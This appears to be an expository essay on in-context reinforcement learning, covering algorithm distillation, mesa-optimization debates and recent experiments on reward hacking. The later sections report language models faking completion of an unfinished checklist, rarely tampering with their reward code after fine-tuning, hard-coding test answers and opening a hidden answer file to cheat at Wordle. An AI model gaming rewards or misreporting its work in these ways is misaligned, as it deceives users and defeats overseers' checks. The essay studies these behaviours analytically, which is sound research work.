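In algorithm distillation, the imitator improved faster than its source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how the source algorithm's training was recorded, rather than to the imitator being the stronger optimizer. Their source algorithms ran many copies of an agent in parallel, 100 in the Dark environments and 16 in Watermaze. The experience of all the copies improved one shared set of weights, but the researchers saved each copy's record separately, so each record showed improvement that came partly from the other copies' experience.

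Suppose the source algorithm needs a million steps to master a room. If 100 copies split those steps, each takes 10,000, so each copy's record shows an agent going from random play to mastery in that many steps. A network that improves as quickly as the agent in one of these records will look 100 times as fast as the source algorithm.

Skipping episodes has a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues ran a source algorithm with a single agent on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. The shortened histories contained the same improvement in 200 episodes, and the network trained on them learned much faster than the source algorithm.

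The network really does learn faster than the source algorithm, because it has only its own experience to work with at test time. It needs less experience because its weights already encode what the tasks have in common, including how to walk to a given square, which the source algorithm has to learn again for every task. Copying its own successes may also help, since a network that repeats its first successful episode will overtake an algorithm that improves gradually.

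These results don't require the imitator to search better than the source algorithm. The source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher than the imitator's, although it had the advantage of separate weights for each task. The training histories end when the source algorithm has stopped improving, so they contain no examples of further improvement. An imitator can still outscore a demonstrator by averaging out its random mistakes, as some of the networks trained on noisy demonstrations did, but this refines a strategy already in the data rather than finding a new one.

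### Matching behaviour or maximizing reward

An imitator's loss rises whenever it departs from the source algorithm's behaviour, even if the departure would earn more reward. Training on reward across episodes, as in RL² and ORBIT, instead favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour nobody demonstrated or intended.

Imitating a source algorithm can delay an exploit without preventing it. Suppose the source algorithm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a certain exploit in each episode, and keeps using it once the exploit earns a high reward. Once reward training has come across the exploit, it pushes the network to use it from the first episode. An ideal imitator starts with the same 1 in 1,000 chance as the source algorithm, and it also keeps using the exploit after it earns a high reward. Over 1,000 episodes, the imitator has a 63 percent chance of trying the exploit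 at least once.

Reward training also has limits, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the network has tried. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models in text-based grid worlds, where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers want. Reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned visible reward before they came across the safe one. Prompts to explore and longer histories did not solve the problem.

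A network trained to imitate a source that explores widely can generalize further beyond its training tasks than one trained on reward. This happened when the good slot machines were odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in testing.

### What each kind of network would do

Let's return to the slot machines, but now give the agent six buttons. The first five operate slot machines, and the designers want the agent to collect coins. The reward comes from a coin counter, but because of bad wiring, the sixth button adds ten to the counter without paying out any coins.

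**Retrieval from a short list.** A network that has stored only "play 1" and "play 2" will never press the sixth button or try machine 4, so it can't discover the fault or learn that machine 4 pays. If the list includes a task in which the sixth button was best, the network will find the exploit as easily as any other stored solution, so its safety here depends entirely on what is on the list.

Retrieval also carries a distinct risk of solving the wrong task competently. Suppose the call-centre software has stored one procedure for cancelling a contract and another for changing an address. When a customer asks to pause a contract for three months, the software classifies the request as a cancellation and carries it out flawlessly, down to the final bill. Negative feedback won't help much if the only alternative is to change the customer's address. The simulated four-legged robot that kept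 walking the wrong way, although its training had covered both directions, may have failed like this. Such a mistake can do more damage than clumsy behaviour, and it is harder to notice because each step looks right.

Adding training tasks reduces this danger, at least within one kind of environment. In Dark Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues found that networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not improve on test tasks. Networks trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18 and 37 percent of all possible tasks, did best.

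The Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues is the clearest model of inference over a broad family of tasks. If button 6 was sometimes the best choice in training, the ideal network will try it and, when the counter jumps, keep pressing it. The network treats the fault as just another task in which button 6 is best. It will not press button 6 if that button was never the best choice in any training task.

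Such a network can also produce an extreme solution that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a heating system has ten dials, each of which goes from 0 to 10. The reward multiplies each setting by a hidden positive or negative number and adds up the results. The best policy turns every dial fully up or fully down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible solutions. A network trained on 500 of them could learn to choose each dial's setting separately and so find the rest. If the rest include turning all ten dials to 10, and the reward ignores the risk of fire, the network can set the building alight with a combination that was not in its training data.

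The family of tasks still limits what the network can find. It can combine dial settings in new ways, but it won't tamper with the thermometer if no solution in the family involves doing so.

A network with a general learning procedure would try the sixth button simply because it hadn't tried it yet. UCB, for example, begins by pulling every arm once, so it would discover the fault within six presses. Trying new actions lets the network solve new tasks, but it also lets the network exploit a badly specified reward. The network can't distinguish the two cases because the counter is its only evidence of what the designers want.

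General learning does not imply powerful search, though. Suppose the fault appears only after eight presses in a particular order. There are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible sequences, too many to try one by one. To find the right one, a system would have to infer how the wiring works and plan a series of presses, not just adjust its estimates as rewards arrive. OmniRL handled unfamiliar grid games but depended on rewards of roughly the size it had seen in training, so it might not even respond properly to a reward of ten.

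### Is this a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own optimization process. Researchers worry that such a network could pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The transformer trained by algorithm distillation looked like an early example because it seemed to contain a reinforcement learning algorithm. But a network can follow the return-to-the-reward rule without comparing plans or judging them against an objective, which weakens this interpretation.

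Some sceptics go further and doubt that in-context reinforcement learning will ever contribute much to what AI systems can do. Their main reason is that the context has limited length, so in a large environment with random outcomes, early observations drop out before the agent has gathered enough of them. They expect anything a network learns in context to be negligible next to what it learned through weight updates.

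OmniRL, which learned to cross FrozenLake on slippery ice, is a better counterexample than Watermaze. Watermaze is sometimes cited because it is richer than a grid, but a single success reveals the goal in both. However, OmniRL's ability came from weight updates on a huge number of random tasks, so the sceptics may still be right about where most capability comes from.

Another objection is that algorithm distillation should not change anyone's mind in either direction. Generative models can imitate agents, and some agents learn, so these models can easily produce a rough copy of a simple learning algorithm. On this view, the experiment shows that a model trained on the histories of learning agents can act like a learning agent, but it provides no evidence that a model trained on other data will develop a hidden agent.

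A similar argument arose earlier over the 2016 slot-machine experiments of Wang and colleagues. A popular online post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, presented the view of Botvinick, one of the researchers, that a network with memory will inevitably develop its own learning algorithm if it is trained with reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks.

One commenter replied that this clearly follows from basic theory. The best strategy for a slot-machine problem must use past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies, so we should expect the trained network to track its rewards. The commenter accepted that the network learns through changes in its internal state, and objected only to treating this as important new evidence. Another commenter had upvoted the post but agreed that it was not new evidence for mesa-optimization.

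Much of the disagreement was about what counts as search. If search means generating possible actions and scoring each against an objective, we can't detect it from good behaviour alone, because a fixed rule might produce the same behaviour. On slot machines, for instance, a network could pick the option with the best recent reward 90 percent of the time and choose at random otherwise. It is hard, though, to imagine a network reliably finding its way through new mazes without something like search. But a definition broad enough to include whatever the network does in mazes also includes every system that adapts quickly, so we would learn little about how dangerous a system is from calling it a mesa-optimizer.

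A stricter definition would require the system to adapt when its objective changes. Without this condition, we could say that any program optimizes for whatever it does. A network that returns to rewarded squares meets the condition only weakly, since it can pursue a goal in any square but no other kind of goal. The risk of extreme solutions depends on the range of objectives and actions a network can handle, which we can't infer from calling it an optimizer.

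Even if in-context learning adds little to a model's capabilities, it could matter for safety if a few rounds of feedback can change how the model behaves.

### Gaming the reward through feedback

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback in the context leads language models to specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. In one task, a user asks the model to check that a team has finished a list of preparations for an expensive experiment. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished. The model scores 1 if it makes the list appear complete and −1 if it doesn't. After a low score, it must reflect on how to do better and try again, with its earlier attempts still in the context.

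OpenAI's GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of the series with feedback. Its true rate without feedback is probably below about 0.03 percent per attempt, so ten independent attempts would produce gaming less than 0.3 percent of the time, which means feedback made a difference. With three more capable models, the share of series that ended in gaming rose from almost zero to as much as 97 percent.

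But this took very little searching, because only gaming could earn the reward. Once an honest report had scored −1, the obvious alternative was a dishonest one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of asking the model to do better. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were unrealistic because they left no honest way to succeed.

In the most serious task, the model could rewrite the code that computed its reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did so with in-context feedback alone. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts at a sequence of easier tasks. In two of the three training runs on attempts found with feedback, the fine-tuned model tampered with its reward in rare cases. It never did so in the three runs on attempts from single tries, but two of those ended early for lack of successful examples. This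 suggests that fine-tuning could carry exploits found in context into the weights, but the experiment was small.

### When the feedback is wrong

Models can also make their answers worse by trusting feedback too much. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two of the tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. All six models became less accurate as they revised their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with each revision, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to alternate between changing its program to fit an incorrect test and repairing it after seeing a correct one.

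For most models, 40 to 70 percent of these errors came from the model reinterpreting the problem so that the false test seemed to make sense. Writing in the expected answer for one particular input, a more obvious trick, was generally less common.

Chen and colleagues then counted the errors that two smaller models made before and after training on reward:

| Model | Before reward training | After reward training | After reward training that included false tests |
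|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Qwen3's errors under false feedback almost quadrupled, while its accuracy on ordinary problems rose only from 47 to 57 percent, so having more correct programs to break can't explain the increase. In ordinary training the tests were right, so following them was always rewarded. The model learned to follow them and kept doing so when the feedback was false.

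Including false tests in training greatly reduced the errors, especially for Qwen3. It also made that model slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, perhaps because it now rejected valid feedback too often.

### Finding an exploit and repeating it

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games so that software could detect when a model used them. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all the earlier ones. They could also access a simulated file system in which a hidden file contained the answer. Two of the five models never opened the file. The other three, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before first opening it, and after that they almost always opened it again.

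The delay alone is not evidence of learning. A model with a fixed 20 percent chance of opening the file in each game would leave it unopened for the first five games about a third of the time. The repetition is more informative, because independent choices would not produce it. Learning from reward could explain it, but so could copying or knowing where the file is. Some models may also be more inclined to cheat than others, in which case an early exploit would predict later ones without learning.

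Roth and colleagues also found that most models cheated more on harder games. Forbidding exploits made cheating less common but did not eliminate it.

### Were the exploits new?

Most of these exploits were probably familiar to the models. Their training text contains many examples of people ticking off unfinished work, looking up answers or writing code just to pass a test. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gamed the checklist in 0.2 percent of single attempts, so feedback made an existing behaviour much more common. Qwen3 hard-coded answers 73 times before Chen and colleagues trained it and 435 times afterwards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes leading models that gamed several grid worlds without training on them.

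Training on reward seems to make models more likely to use such shortcuts, even in unfamiliar settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training and finds that the training increased specification gaming. After training, the models also mentioned more often that they could score highly without doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on many minor exploits also exploited new settings.

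A model can therefore game an unfamiliar task without inventing anything if it recognizes a chance to use a familiar kind of shortcut. This resembles retrieval, but the model retrieves a general strategy that applies to many more tasks than a stored solution does. Such gaming is a more realistic danger for current models than a network that searches millions of button sequences, and it requires much less optimization.

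These experiments are weaker evidence about networks that only imitate, because most of the models had been trained on reward. R1-Distill 8B is the closest to a pure imitator, since it learned to reason by copying the outputs of DeepSeek's reward-trained model R1. Before Chen and colleagues trained it on reward, it already made 61 of the errors they counted. It may have picked up R1's habit of revising a program to satisfy the latest test, but that habit doesn't involve searching for new exploits.
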